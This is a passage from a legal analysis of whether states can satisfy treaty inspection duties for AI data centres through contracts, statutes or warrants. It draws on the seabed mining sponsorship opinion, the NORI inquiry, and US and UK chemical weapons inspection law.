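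The state has trouble even qualifying for the exception. Nothing in the example suggests that its constitution forbids inspections (a legal right for owners to refuse them would raise a separate question). Its obstacle is the missing statute. The lack of a statute is not a constitutional obligation, and "unable" covers it only on a generous reading.

If a court did read the clause generously, it would ask how hard the state tried to get the inspectors in, as under the diligence view, and also how hard it tried to give them what they would have learned inside. Even a state that had no way to get the inspectors in would still be expected to try to provide that information by other means.

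Part X of the chemical rules gives a fairly detailed idea of the work. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the state must start recording vehicles leaving the site. Once at the perimeter, the inspectors can watch the exits, check departing vehicles under managed access, and take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around it. They can do all this while the two sides are still arguing about access to the inside, which the state has up to 108 hours to provide.

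The state in the example could put cameras on the public road that afternoon to show whether lorries were carrying servers away. But the firm could send the records of a training run over the network, or delete them in seconds. Monitoring the exits of a data centre would therefore have to include the network connection, and 108 hours would be far too long. The state could also ask the electricity company for hourly consumption figures and hand over customs records of imported chips.

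The state should also keep proposing terms for a visit. Part X lists measures such as logging off computers, letting inspectors choose a random sample of rooms, and, in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to some areas. A state can also let inspectors look in from the doorway to show that a closed room isn't being used to break the treaty. The developer in the example will not discuss terms, so these proposals may all fail. But if the state makes a written offer that addresses the trade secrets objection and the developer rejects it, the offer is good evidence of the state's effort.

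Whether these substitutes are enough depends on what the inspectors want to know. Electricity and customs records might nearly settle roughly how many advanced chips the building holds, but evidence from outside would probably leave a lot of doubt about whether the developer trained a prohibited model or was merely serving customers. To establish that, the inspectors would need computer logs or interviews with engineers. The developer controls these as well, and a state without a statute cannot compel the developer to provide them, just as it cannot compel access to the building.

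Good faith limits what the state can offer. A tour of the site's exterior would not satisfy the clause, and neither would electricity records that arrived three weeks late. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention also requires the clause to be read in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and inspectors could verify very little if every developer could refuse access and every government could respond with electricity records. A state that relies on the fallback once, after a refusal it had no reason to expect, is in a much better position than one that relies on it at every visit, because after the first refusal "every reasonable effort" would soon have to include passing a law.

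On these facts the state would probably be in breach even under the reading of treaties most favourable to it, unless its substitutes answered the inspectors' question. A state could have a much stronger case if it had a good inspection statute but its court had refused a warrant on constitutional grounds. If that state delivered the electricity and network records the same day and pressed the developer to accept a restricted visit, it would have kept its promise, even if the inspectors remained unsure what the data centre had been doing.

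## Whether voluntary or contractual access can satisfy the state's duty

A state without an inspection statute fares poorly under nearly every reading discussed so far. Its government could reply that this is unfair, because diligence means reasonable effort, and an agreement with a willing company may get inspectors into a data centre this spring, while a bill could spend two years in parliament. Among people who accept the diligence standard, the main dispute is probably whether a state can be diligent while relying on a firm's consent or contract, or whether that reliance is itself a failure of diligence.

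A state has practical reasons to rely on a company's agreement to admit inspectors. Inspectors at a data centre need engineers to explain what they are seeing, and a company that has agreed to a visit will probably be more helpful than one compelled by a warrant. A government could also reasonably expect a company that has already admitted inspectors ten times to admit them again.

Critics can answer that the arrangement leaves the government with almost nothing it can do once the company changes its mind. The ten earlier visits are also weak evidence that the company would admit inspectors who were about to see something it wants to hide, since that is when it has most reason to refuse.

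The kind of consent the state relies on matters. Voluntary access, as under the memorandum in the example, depends on a choice that the company may reverse. A company owes contractual access under a contract, though no statute requires it. If the company refuses, it has at least broken a promise that a court might enforce.

### The miner, the sponsor and the Authority

The closest judicial authority is the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, which also contains the leading interpretation of "to ensure". From paragraph 212, the Chamber considered what measures a state must take regarding a private miner.

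A company that wants to explore the seabed beyond national jurisdiction signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority. Its sponsoring state issues a certificate accepting responsibility under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and may also sign a separate contract with the company, called a sponsorship agreement. The state is not a party to the company's contract with the Authority, but it must ensure that the company keeps it. Under an AI treaty, the developer would be in the mining company's position, the host state in the sponsoring state's, and the inspectorate in the Authority's.

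The ITLOS Chamber unanimously advised that a sponsoring state cannot meet its obligations only by signing a contract with the miner. The sponsorship agreement alone is tempting to a small government because it needs little parliamentary time and few specialist officials.

### Why a contract could not replace a law

The Chamber started with the text of Annex III of the convention, which refers to "laws and regulations" and to administrative measures. It held that the sponsor's measures must therefore take those forms, and a private agreement takes neither. It also reasoned that a sponsor may not be able to enforce all of a miner's obligations through contracts or administrative measures alone, and that in a number of countries enforcement requires support in domestic law.

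A contract also gives the Authority and the other states no rights. If the sponsor neglects its side of the agreement, only the miner can invoke it against the sponsor, and the miner has the least reason to complain about lax supervision.

The Chamber was also worried about secrecy. The convention does not require a sponsorship agreement, and if there is one, nobody has to publish it or show it to the Authority. Other states therefore cannot easily check what the sponsor has arranged. The Republic of Nauru's *Sponsorship Agreement* (2017) with its miner became public as an exhibit to an American securities filing. Even that version omits passages, on the ground that they were immaterial and would probably cause competitive harm if published. An AI developer that never sold shares to the public might not have to file anything.

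The Chamber held that a sponsor does not meet its duty to assist the Authority merely by concluding a contract under its own law.

A statute may not be enough either. The Chamber thought that a sponsor might also need administrative measures, including active supervision of the miner, and that the sponsor should keep its rules under review. It suggested that national law might cover the miner's finances, technical capacity, and penalties for non-compliance. It cited German and Czech laws on deep seabed mining as examples.

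Of the Chamber's remarks, those on timing count most against governments that prefer to wait and see. A sponsoring state does not need its laws in place before the miner signs with the Authority, but it needs them for as long as the contract lasts. Without them, it fails to exercise due diligence even if the miner causes no damage. On this reasoning, a state that relies on voluntary or contractual access instead of legislating breaches its duty well before any firm refuses access.

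### How far the reasoning reaches

A government defending its contract with an AI developer could distinguish the opinion, most obviously by arguing that the seabed convention mentions laws and regulations, while an AI treaty might not. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement requires "the necessary steps", and in Avena the ICJ let the United States choose its own means. If a treaty does not specify the means, a contract could qualify.

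This is a good argument, but the Chamber went further beyond the text than it first appears. The words about laws and regulations come from a clause that exempts sponsoring states from liability if they have legislated, and on its face the clause does not require them to legislate. The Chamber inferred that duty by reading the clause with other provisions, which require sponsors to take all necessary measures and to act within their legal systems. A court that reasoned in the same way might infer a duty to legislate from an AI treaty that does not expressly impose one.

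The government could also point out that the Chamber declined to give specific advice on measures, because each sponsor must decide what suits its own legal system (paragraphs 227 to 229). But sponsors do not have "absolute discretion" (paragraph 230). They must weigh the options reasonably and act in good faith, and the Chamber can hear a challenge if they do not. Under the seabed regime, a sponsor can therefore choose which laws to adopt, but it must adopt some. Under a treaty that does not specify the means, a state might also be free to choose a contract, provided that the choice was reasonable.

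Another difference is that the seabed is the common heritage of humankind, while an AI developer owns or rents its building. The developer needs no sponsor, so its government has not vouched for it in the same way, which weakens the analogy. But a government has far more practical power over a building on its own territory than over a ship in the middle of the Pacific. If a contract is not enough to satisfy a distant sponsor's duty, it is not obvious why it should be enough for a state whose police can quickly reach the site.

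In paragraph 239, the Chamber held that a sponsoring state's diligence inherently includes making its contractor's obligations enforceable. This holding is the easiest to apply to AI firms because it follows from the idea of diligence and does not depend on the wording of Annex III. It is a strong argument against relying on goodwill or unenforceable pledges, but a less clear one against relying on a contract, which a ministry can sue to enforce.

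All of the Chamber's reasoning would apply to AI only if the treaty required measures in domestic law, or contained language from which a court could infer that requirement. The treaty would also have to include a duty to assist the inspectorate, as most verification treaties probably would in some form. Finally, outsiders would have to be unable to read or enforce the access contract.

Negotiators could require each state to deposit its access contracts with the inspectorate and to give the inspectorate a right to enforce them in local courts, which many legal systems allow. A state that did both would have answered the objections about outsiders' rights and secrecy, and it might well be diligent if the treaty did not specify how to secure access. The state in the example has no access contract at all, so the Chamber's reasoning applies to it with more force than to the sponsoring states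 it considered in 2011.

### The Metals Company and its two sponsors

The companies whose applications led to the 2011 opinion have since tested the regime. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), both now subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The Authority has still not finished its rules for commercial mining. In March 2025 the firm's American subsidiary announced that it would apply for a permit under US law instead, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) recounts. The United States is not a party to the seabed convention. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, warned that unilateral mining would violate international law.

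The firm had lobbied for American support, and the international seabed provisions of an executive order by President Trump appear to have followed that lobbying, according to ASIL Insights (2025). In April 2025 the subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that issues the permits, to mine about 25,000 square kilometres. In early 2026 it submitted a new application covering about 65,000 square kilometres, which NOAA had found in substantial compliance with American requirements by March, according to Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026). On 9 November the firm said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

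#### The inquiry

The Authority could not stop an American agency from issuing a permit, but could question its own contractors, whose contracts contain a clause on supplying information. In July 2025 its council asked for an inquiry into possible breaches of contract. ITLOS's *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that the secretary-general sent a general request to every contractor in January 2026, and that all 21 replied that nothing put them at risk of non-compliance. NORI added that the secretary-general "is not empowered to assume an active supervisory or monitoring role".

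In March the Authority went on to ask NORI whether it had done or planned anything that might help someone appropriate part of the seabed outside the convention, and whether it had acted inconsistently with its exclusive rights in its contract area. It also asked whether any such activity included sharing exploration data with outsiders, and set a deadline of 31 May for the answers.

NORI replied by asking for the legal basis of the questions and the procedure the Authority meant to follow. The commission running the inquiry was between meetings, and its chair said she could not take a position on its behalf. NORI took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber on 5 June, and TOML brought a parallel case. These were the first contentious cases to reach the Chamber under this part of the convention.

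The Authority complained of the companies' "persistent refusal to engage in the process". NORI argued that it could not respond properly until it knew the case against it. On 18 July the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to explain its procedure and its questions, so that NORI could answer meaningfully within a reasonable time. It also told both sides to cooperate, but did not grant NORI's request to suspend the inquiry. *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) concludes that the orders preserve the Authority's supervisory role while adding procedural safeguards. The order was provisional, and the Chamber did not decide whether NORI had broken its contract or whether the Authority had treated it unfairly.

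Two days later the International Seabed Authority (2026) approved a five-year extension of NORI's exploration contract. Many delegations wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, as the Authority had promised the Chamber it would. France, Germany and several other states added that their approval did not limit what the Authority might do later. Keeping them separate was probably fair to NORI, but it meant the Authority could not use the renewal to get answers.

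The council also gave the commission until the end of the second part of the next annual session, normally in mid-2027, to provide the explanations, so NORI may not have to answer until more than a year after the questions arrived. An AI inspectorate that waited that long for answers would learn very little about a training run.

#### What the sponsors did

Nauru, which now calls itself Naoero, sided with its contractor, NORI. It told the Chamber that the case was about due process, not whether NORI had complied. PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that the government described the order as a unanimous decision in NORI's favour. That description is only partly right, since the inquiry continues. Tonga welcomed the contract extensions at the council.

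A sponsor may legitimately argue that its contractor deserves a fair hearing, and the Chamber found NORI's claimed right to one plausible. Nauru's and Tonga's financial arrangements are more awkward. The Metals Company (2025) told US regulators that NORI and Nauru had signed a revised sponsorship agreement on 29 May 2025, about two months after the firm announced that it was turning to US law. The Assay's *The Metals Company and Nauru Sign Updated Sponsorship Agreement* reports that the agreement acknowledges the American permit system as a possible alternative. Matangi Tonga's *Tonga renews sponsorship agreement with Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd* (2025) reports that Tonga renewed its own agreement that August.

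Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against deep-sea mining, argues that the revised agreements entitle both states to extra payments if the United States authorises a Metals Company subsidiary to mine the international seabed. If that is correct, each sponsor stands to gain from the kind of activity the Authority is asking its contractor about. This would be hard to reconcile with the good faith the Chamber required of sponsors in 2011, although a court would want to read the full agreements first. In July 2026 the Authority's council urged sponsors to report non-compliance by their contractors and the measures they had taken in response.

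Nauru has more than a contract. It passed a seabed minerals law in 2024, and the Government of Nauru's *Nauru Seabed Minerals Authority Regulations 2025* (2025) provide for annual compliance statements and set out what happens when sponsorship ends. Nauru may therefore have satisfied the formal part of the 2011 opinion. Its conduct raises the harder question of how effective such laws are when the government has a financial reason not to enforce them.

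NORI's contract requires it to give information directly to the Authority, whereas inspectors would have no such direct claim on an AI developer that had promised access only to its government. But the contract also let NORI challenge the Authority's questions in court before answering them, and the Authority had no quick way to get an answer. In serious cases the Authority can threaten to end the contract, but that threat is weaker against NORI because its sister firm may soon hold an American permit. The threat could be similarly weak against an AI developer with data centres in a country outside the treaty.

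### What the state can do the day after a refusal

If the developer in the example turns the inspectors away, the government's immediate options depend mostly on what kind of arrangement it made beforehand.

If the government relied on goodwill alone and the company then refuses access, officials can call its executives, offer better terms for managed access, and complain publicly. They can also ask parliament for an emergency law, but that could take weeks. The government may have no written record of what the company agreed to, so it might struggle even to prove to the other parties that it had arranged a visit. A court applying the diligence standard would find little in the government's favour apart from past visits that had gone well.

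A signed pledge strengthens the government's evidence more than its powers. Officials can cite the pledge against the company, and in some countries investors or customers might have a claim if a public promise misled them. But those claims would be slow and would not get an inspector into the building. The pledge may even hurt the government's case, because it shows that officials foresaw the need for access and settled for a text that nobody could enforce.

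#### A contract with penalties

A contract lets the government sue as soon as a developer refuses access, but suing may not secure the inspection. Suppose the contract sets a penalty of $20 million for each refusal, and the developer believes that a glimpse of its hardware would be worth $200 million to a rival. The developer will probably pay the penalty and continue to refuse access. The state would then collect $20 million, but there would be no inspection and the other treaty parties would learn nothing.

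A contract is more useful if it lets a judge order the company to admit the inspectors. Courts in some countries are reluctant to make such orders when damages would be an adequate remedy, so the contract should record the company's agreement that damages would be inadequate. It could also name a court that can hear the case within hours. A company that still refuses after the judge makes the order is defying the court as well as breaching the contract.

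Larger penalties would not solve two other problems. First, a contract generally binds only the parties to it. If the developer rents space in someone else's data centre, the landlord who controls entry may not have agreed to admit inspectors, and a later buyer of the site may not take on the developer's obligation. Second, the ministry and the developer can change the terms between themselves. A ministry that wants to keep a large employer happy might waive a visit or soften a clause, and the other treaty parties might never find out. Nauru and NORI changed their agreement within months of the turn to US law, and outsiders could learn of the change partly because securities rules required disclosure.

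#### A contract backed by a statute

If a statute backs the contract, an official can apply for a warrant, and the police can enforce it against whoever controls the site. Depending on the law, the ministry might also fine the company or suspend its licence. The contract would still be useful because it can settle in advance which rooms are sensitive, who will escort the inspectors, and how they must handle chip designs, leaving less to dispute when they arrive.

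Most visits under this arrangement would probably go ahead by consent, without a warrant. A diligent state can therefore use consent as its usual method, as long as it can compel access when consent fails. This seems better than a simple yes or no, since it keeps the practical advantages of cooperation without letting the company decide whether the state complies with its treaty.

A state that has only just joined the treaty deserves some leniency. While its parliament is passing a law, a contract enforceable by urgent court order may be the most we can reasonably expect. The case for leniency weakens as the months pass, and leniency should end sooner if the data centre trains the most capable models.

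Even with a statute, someone in the government has to decide to use it. If the minister sympathises with the developer and the ministry delays applying for the warrant, the state has the right law but has not enforced it with the vigilance the ICJ required in Pulp Mills.

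## Whether an owner's legal right to refuse inspectors excuses the state

A statute can also obstruct verification by giving a building's owner the legal right to turn inspectors away. A developer that used this right would be acting lawfully at home, and its government could claim that it was only respecting the law. The United States has such a statute for chemical inspections, and it is a useful test for AI because many leading developers are American.

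Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* in October 1998, about eighteen months after the convention took effect, and this late passage delayed inspections of American industry. The act's provisions on consent, warrants, obstruction and presidential denial are still in force. Apart from cross-references, their wording is unchanged in the November 2025 Government Publishing Office edition of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

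### What happens when an American owner refuses

A routine inspection begins when the OPCW notifies the State Department, the US National Authority. The department must give the owner written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The government must then ask for the owner's consent. Under section 305 of the Act, the owner may withhold it "for any reason or no reason". Even a facility agreement, in which the US government and the OPCW settle the procedures for inspecting a particular site, cannot limit this right.

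If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. The judge must find that the inspection follows a lawful general scheme, but does not need evidence that anybody has broken the law. Officials must show, among other things, that the site has to report its chemicals, that the OPCW selected it under the convention's procedures, and that the visit would not exceed the yearly limits on inspections. If their affidavit covers the required points, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. The owner normally has no chance to argue against the warrant, because the judge hears only the government's side unless the government requests otherwise.

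A challenge inspection is much harder to force on an unwilling owner. The government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that somebody has violated or is violating the Act. Officials must give the judge appropriate evidence or reasons from the country that requested the inspection. That country's suspicion may not be enough, and its government may not want to explain to an American court how its intelligence service got the information.

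Section 306 makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse entry to an inspection "authorized by this Act", or to delay or disrupt one. The most sensible reading is that an inspection is authorised only once the owner consents or a judge issues a warrant. This makes section 306 consistent with the owner's right to refuse under section 305. On this reading, an owner may refuse officials who have no warrant, but breaks the law by keeping them out once they return with one.

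The 1998 Act set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for such a refusal and counted each day as a separate violation. An AI developer might be willing to pay that to protect valuable secrets. But a knowing violation can also lead to up to a year in prison, and federal courts can order the owner to comply.

Section 307 lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection might threaten national security. Such a refusal is plainly an act of the state, whatever the owner wants. The IAEA accepted a similar right in its agreement with the United States, but the chemical convention requires access to declared industrial plants without any such exception. A president who used section 307 to stop a routine inspection would therefore probably put the United States in breach, even under the diligence view.

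Section 308 bars the government from requiring a company to waive its constitutional rights for chemical inspections as a condition of a federal contract. Section 102 extends the rule to anyone who receives a benefit from the United States. Agencies may still inspect a contractor to check that it is performing its contract. A similar rule for AI would remove one of the easier ways to get access, since the government could not make a developer's advance consent a condition of doing business with it.

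Congress took the same approach to nuclear inspections. Under the U.S. Code's *Consents, warrants, and complementary access*, which covers visits under the Additional Protocol, an owner may refuse for any reason or none, and the government can then seek an administrative warrant. An American law on AI inspections might well follow this pattern.

### Whether a warrant could arrive in time

An owner's right to refuse does little damage to a treaty if a judge can override the refusal before the inspectors arrive. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the time available for this depends on the chemicals at the site. Schedule 1 chemicals have been used or developed as weapons and have little or no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, while industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. The convention also covers many plants that make other organic chemicals.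 *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms from the UK National Authority, gives the minimum notice for each type of site.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts the inspectors. Under BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the rules in force in April 2026, officials have six hours after hearing from the OPCW to deliver the notice to the owner, who then has four hours to consent. If the owner does not consent in that time, BIS seeks a warrant, up to about ten hours after hearing from the OPCW. For challenge inspections, BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* also gives owners four hours, but sets no fixed time for delivering the notice.

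| Inspection | Minimum notice from the OPCW | Time left for a warrant after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, routine | 24 hours before inspectors enter the country | 14 hours before they enter |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before they reach the site | 38 hours before they reach it |
| Schedule 3 and other chemical plants | 120 hours before they reach the site | 110 hours before they reach it |
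| Challenge inspection | 12 hours before they enter the country | 8 hours before they enter, if the owner gets the notice at once |

The times in the last column are estimates based on the American rules. They exclude the journey from the airport, for which the convention allows up to 12 hours on a routine visit, so officials would have up to 26 hours in the tightest routine case. Officials can also start on the affidavit before the owner replies, because the OPCW's notice contains much of what the judge needs. Although the Act sets no deadline in hours for the judge, an administrative warrant should usually arrive in time, and a routine inspection would lose a few hours at worst.

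In a challenge inspection, too, the main difficulty is showing probable cause, not getting a warrant in time. The state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them inside the site, which leaves 116 hours for a warrant if the owner refuses promptly. It is hard to predict how an American judge would treat the warrant request because, according to the UKNA, no country has yet requested a challenge inspection.

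An AI treaty with much shorter notice than the chemical rules would cause problems that those rules avoid. If inspectors could arrive at a data centre six hours after notifying the government, officials following the American procedure might still be waiting for the owner's answer. Negotiators who want short notice would have to ask states to shorten these domestic steps or drop the request for consent.

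### Limits from the Constitution and limits from Congress

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and usually requires a warrant based on probable cause. It applies to businesses as well as homes, though less strictly. So even if the government had deleted the words "for any reason or no reason" from the Act, an owner who refused would still have been entitled to make officials get a warrant, unless an exception to the warrant requirement applied.

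In September 1996, Richard Shiffrin of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee what the Fourth Amendment required for inspections under the bill then before Congress (*Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons*, 1996). He expected most owners to consent, since the chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. If an owner refused, he said, an administrative warrant would be enough for a routine inspection, because chemical companies were already heavily regulated and a company that declared a plant knew that inspectors might come.

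Shiffrin thought an administrative warrant would also be enough for a challenge inspection of a declared plant, and that the Constitution might require a criminal warrant only at undeclared sites. But in 1998 Congress required a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection that an owner refuses, whether or not the site is declared. If the Justice Department was right, part of that requirement came from Congress rather than the Constitution.

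Several other limits are political choices. The Act forbids anyone to send samples from an American inspection to a foreign laboratory, although the Fourth Amendment has nothing to do with a laboratory's location. The convention allows inspectors to send samples to laboratories that the OPCW has approved, so the ban causes a conflict only if they choose one abroad. Congress also exempted mixtures with less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical from routine inspections. The president's power to deny inspections and the rule protecting contractors are political choices too.

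*Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton 1992), a report written with Edward Tanzman and Barry Kellman for the Defense Nuclear Agency, advised the government to require waivers from contractors and licensees whose work involved national security. The report described such waivers as probably constitutional if they were rationally related to the government's interest, but Congress prohibited them despite this advice.

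The Chemical Weapons Convention's clause on property and searches covers only a state's constitutional obligations, and only in challenge inspections. Suppose an American judge refuses a criminal warrant for a declared plant because the evidence is too weak. The United States would want to rely on the clause, but the other parties could quote its own Justice Department, which had said that the Constitution required only an administrative warrant. On that view, the criminal warrant requirement comes from a statute, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its statutes to justify failing to perform a treaty.

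While governments were still negotiating the convention, Stockton warned in a report that a judge's refusal to issue a warrant for a declared site could put the United States in breach. One of his suggestions was to let states refuse challenge inspections that conflicted with their "legal obligations", which might have included obligations under an ordinary statute. The final text refers to constitutional obligations instead, which gives Congress much less freedom to create new excuses.

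Shiffrin told the senators that if the Fourth Amendment blocked a challenge inspection, the United States would remain "in full compliance" with the convention. That conclusion seems too generous, because the state must still make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. His reasoning also doesn't cover routine inspections, for which the convention has no similar clause. If a judge refused an administrative warrant for a declared plant, the United States would be in breach under the strict view, since its courts are part of the state.

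### The dispute over searches without a warrant

American lawyers argued about these questions for a decade before Congress acted. In *Arms Control Inspection*, Koplow (1988) concluded that the United States could lawfully carry out many proposed inspections, but that some would need a warrant and others would be unconstitutional. He wanted negotiators to consider the Fourth Amendment before they agreed to a treaty.

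In 1988 Tanzman explored several ways to inspect without a warrant. The most promising was the Supreme Court's exception for closely regulated industries, in which owners expect less privacy. Commentators disagreed about whether it covered chemical companies. By 1992 Tanzman and his co-authors thought Congress could settle the matter for plants with Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals by creating a detailed regulatory scheme and telling owners what inspections to expect. They also wanted the convention to fix the frequency and scope of the visits so that owners would know what they had to accept.

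Carnahan argued in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* (1991) that the Fourth Amendment would not normally apply to OPCW inspectors, because it restricts the US government and they would not work for it. American courts had allowed prosecutors to use evidence from searches by foreign police, even when American agents had passed on a tip or attended the search. The amendment applied only if the search became a joint venture or the foreign police acted as agents of the Americans. Carnahan thought the same test should govern arms control inspections, so that American officials could help the inspectors without turning the visit into an American search.

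Koplow had rejected this reasoning, arguing that inspectors who received help from US officials would face the same limits as those officials. The current rules make his position more convincing, because BIS does much more than help. Its staff lead the inspections, escort the inspectors, and decide whether a request to see a particular room or record is reasonable. Carnahan himself warned that the Fourth Amendment could apply if American officials became part of the inspection team. These inspections also take place on American soil, unlike most foreign police searches.

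Even Carnahan recommended an administrative warrant as a precaution. He expected that the owner of one of the tens of thousands of sites open to challenge inspections would eventually refuse, perhaps to hide an unrelated crime or out of hostility to arms control. The Supreme Court had held in 1978 that officials could obtain warrants for workplace safety inspections by showing they had chosen the business under a neutral plan. Carnahan thought an international body's decision to inspect was about as neutral as a plan could be.

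That argument works well for routine inspections, which the OPCW assigns partly by random selection and risk. It is weaker for challenge inspections, because a government that accuses a particular factory has not chosen it by a neutral plan. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, argued that administrative warrants could not justify these inspections and that officials would probably lack the evidence for criminal warrants. They concluded that the convention was "constitutionally infirm". They were writing about an earlier version of the legislation, which would have stopped courts from issuing injunctions against inspections. The 1998 Act instead lets anyone subject to a search challenge the search's constitutionality in court.

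Another critic, the law professor John Yoo, is quoted in testimony published by the Cato Institute. He thought it unclear whether the Supreme Court would extend the exception for regulated industries to on-site inspections. More broadly, he objected that the convention's verification procedures transferred American sovereignty to an international organisation. A warrant from an American judge partly answers that objection because it leaves an American official in control of forced entry.

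Congress mostly avoided this dispute by requiring a warrant whenever an owner refuses. That was sensible for routine inspections, since the warrants are easy to get and make a successful constitutional challenge less likely. The same approach would probably suit declared data centres. AI companies are less heavily regulated than chemical companies, so the exception that allows warrantless searches might not cover them, but an inspectorate could still choose data centres under a neutral plan. Challenge inspections would remain difficult, particularly if the only evidence was a foreign government's suspicion about how a company had used its chips.

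### Britain's approach

British law gives the owner no comparable right to refuse. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* allows a government minister to authorise a routine or challenge inspection without asking a judge or seeking the owner's consent. The authorisation names the inspectors and describes the area they may enter. Within that area, they have the rights of access set out in the convention's verification annex. Police officers may help them and use reasonable force.

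The occupier can ask to see a copy of the authorisation but cannot challenge its validity in court until the inspection is over. Nobody else can delay the inspection by bringing a case. An American owner, by contrast, can sue over the constitutionality of a search and might persuade a court to stop it while the case continues. This may be the biggest practical difference between the two systems for a treaty with short deadlines.

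British penalties are milder in that a person who wilfully obstructs an inspector, or who refuses an official's request without a reasonable excuse, can be fined but not imprisoned. A reasonable excuse protects that person from conviction but does not remove the inspectors' right to enter, so the law relies more on the power to enter than on the threat of punishment.

Under the British method, an owner with a good objection must wait until the inspectors have left, by which time they may already have seen a trade secret. The American Act protects owners better both before and after a visit. If inspectors disclose or take proprietary information without authorisation, the owner can claim compensation from the US government, which has to disprove the claim once the owner has made an initial case. Britain could add a similar right without slowing inspections, and an AI treaty could recommend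 one to every party. Developers would have less reason to refuse inspectors if they expected fair payment for lost secrets.

A treaty usually lets states choose between these systems. The British system makes timely access more certain, but a state that requires warrants can still keep its promise if its judges act quickly and apply a standard that officials can meet.

### When a right to refuse is a real obstacle

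Suppose the state in the example of the closed data centre has a law like the American one for routine inspections. The inspectorate gives 48 hours' notice, and the developer refuses four hours after hearing about it. Officials obtain an administrative warrant that evening, and the inspectors enter on time. The developer has used its right to refuse, but here that right only requires the government to get a warrant from a judge. The state has still provided access, so it has not broken the treaty under any of the readings discussed so far.

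If officials do not apply for a warrant, the state can no longer use the owner's right to refuse as an excuse. Under the American Act, the government "may seek" a warrant after a refusal, which leaves it a choice, though BIS's own rules commit it to seeking one. A court could treat a decision not to apply as the state's own failure, even if the developer acted lawfully, just as it could if a ministry left any other inspection law unused.

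A judge's refusal is harder to assess. If officials forgot to include a required document, the state has probably failed the diligence test. If they did everything correctly and the judge made a mistake, the state has a reasonable defence under that test but not under the strict view. If parliament set a standard of evidence that officials could almost never meet, a careful application would not make up for that flaw in the law.

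If the law gives owners a right to refuse that no judge can override, every inspection depends on the company's consent. Parliament could remove this obstacle, just as it could enact an inspection statute where none exists, so the owner's right gives the state little excuse under either the strict view or the diligence view.

A constitution that gave owners an absolute right to refuse inspectors would cause the most difficulty, since parliament might be unable to change it. American courts will not enforce a treaty provision that violates the Constitution, as Carnahan recognised, but the United States remains bound by its promise to the other parties. A state should deal with the conflict before it joins, by negotiating a clause like the one for chemical challenge inspections.

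## How treaty bodies have dealt with uncooperative private facilities

International inspectors have visited private plants for decades, but there is little public record of what happens when an owner refuses access. The best-documented failures occurred because a government had not passed the necessary law or did not want the inspectors there. The longest kept inspectors out of the American chemical industry for about three years.

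### The American chemical industry, 1997 to 2000

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, four days before it took effect. Its first industry declarations were due by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. The government sent the OPCW a declaration in May, but Leklem (1998), in *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency*, reports that it left out commercial plants because Congress had not yet passed the law extending the convention's duties to companies.

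A dispute over Russian missile exports to Iran, more than any concern about chemical plants, delayed Congress's bill to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate passed a version in May 1997. In November the House attached its version to a separate bill that would have punished Russian firms for helping Iran build missiles. The Clinton administration wanted to deal with the Russian exports without sanctions, so the Senate put off a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the legislation became law in October 1998 as part of a large spending act.

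Even after the statute passed, inspections could not start until the president told the agencies to write rules, which he did in June 1999. The Commerce Department published a draft in July and issued the final version on 30 December. Its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) gave companies until 30 March 2000 to submit their first declarations, along with annual declarations for 1997, 1998 and 1999. The Arms Control Association expected inspections to begin that May, three years after the convention took effect.

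Inspectors had far less trouble at government sites. Leklem reports that by April 1998 the OPCW had carried out more than 200 inspections worldwide, about 60 of them in the United States. They covered 35 military or government-related facilities, and inspectors were also continuously monitoring three army sites. One American official said problems had been "few and far between". The government could admit inspectors to its own facilities without waiting for Congress to act, but it needed a statute to give them access to private ones.

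The American chemical industry had supported ratification and accepted the burden of reporting and inspections, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*. But it lacked instructions. When the Commerce Department asked for comments on its draft rules, one respondent wanted a registry number for every chemical they covered. The department declined because, by conservative estimates, there were at least 25,000 of them. Congress and the administration, and therefore the state, were responsible for the failure, since a company can hardly be blamed for not reporting a plant that no law had told it to report.

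### What the OPCW and other governments did about it

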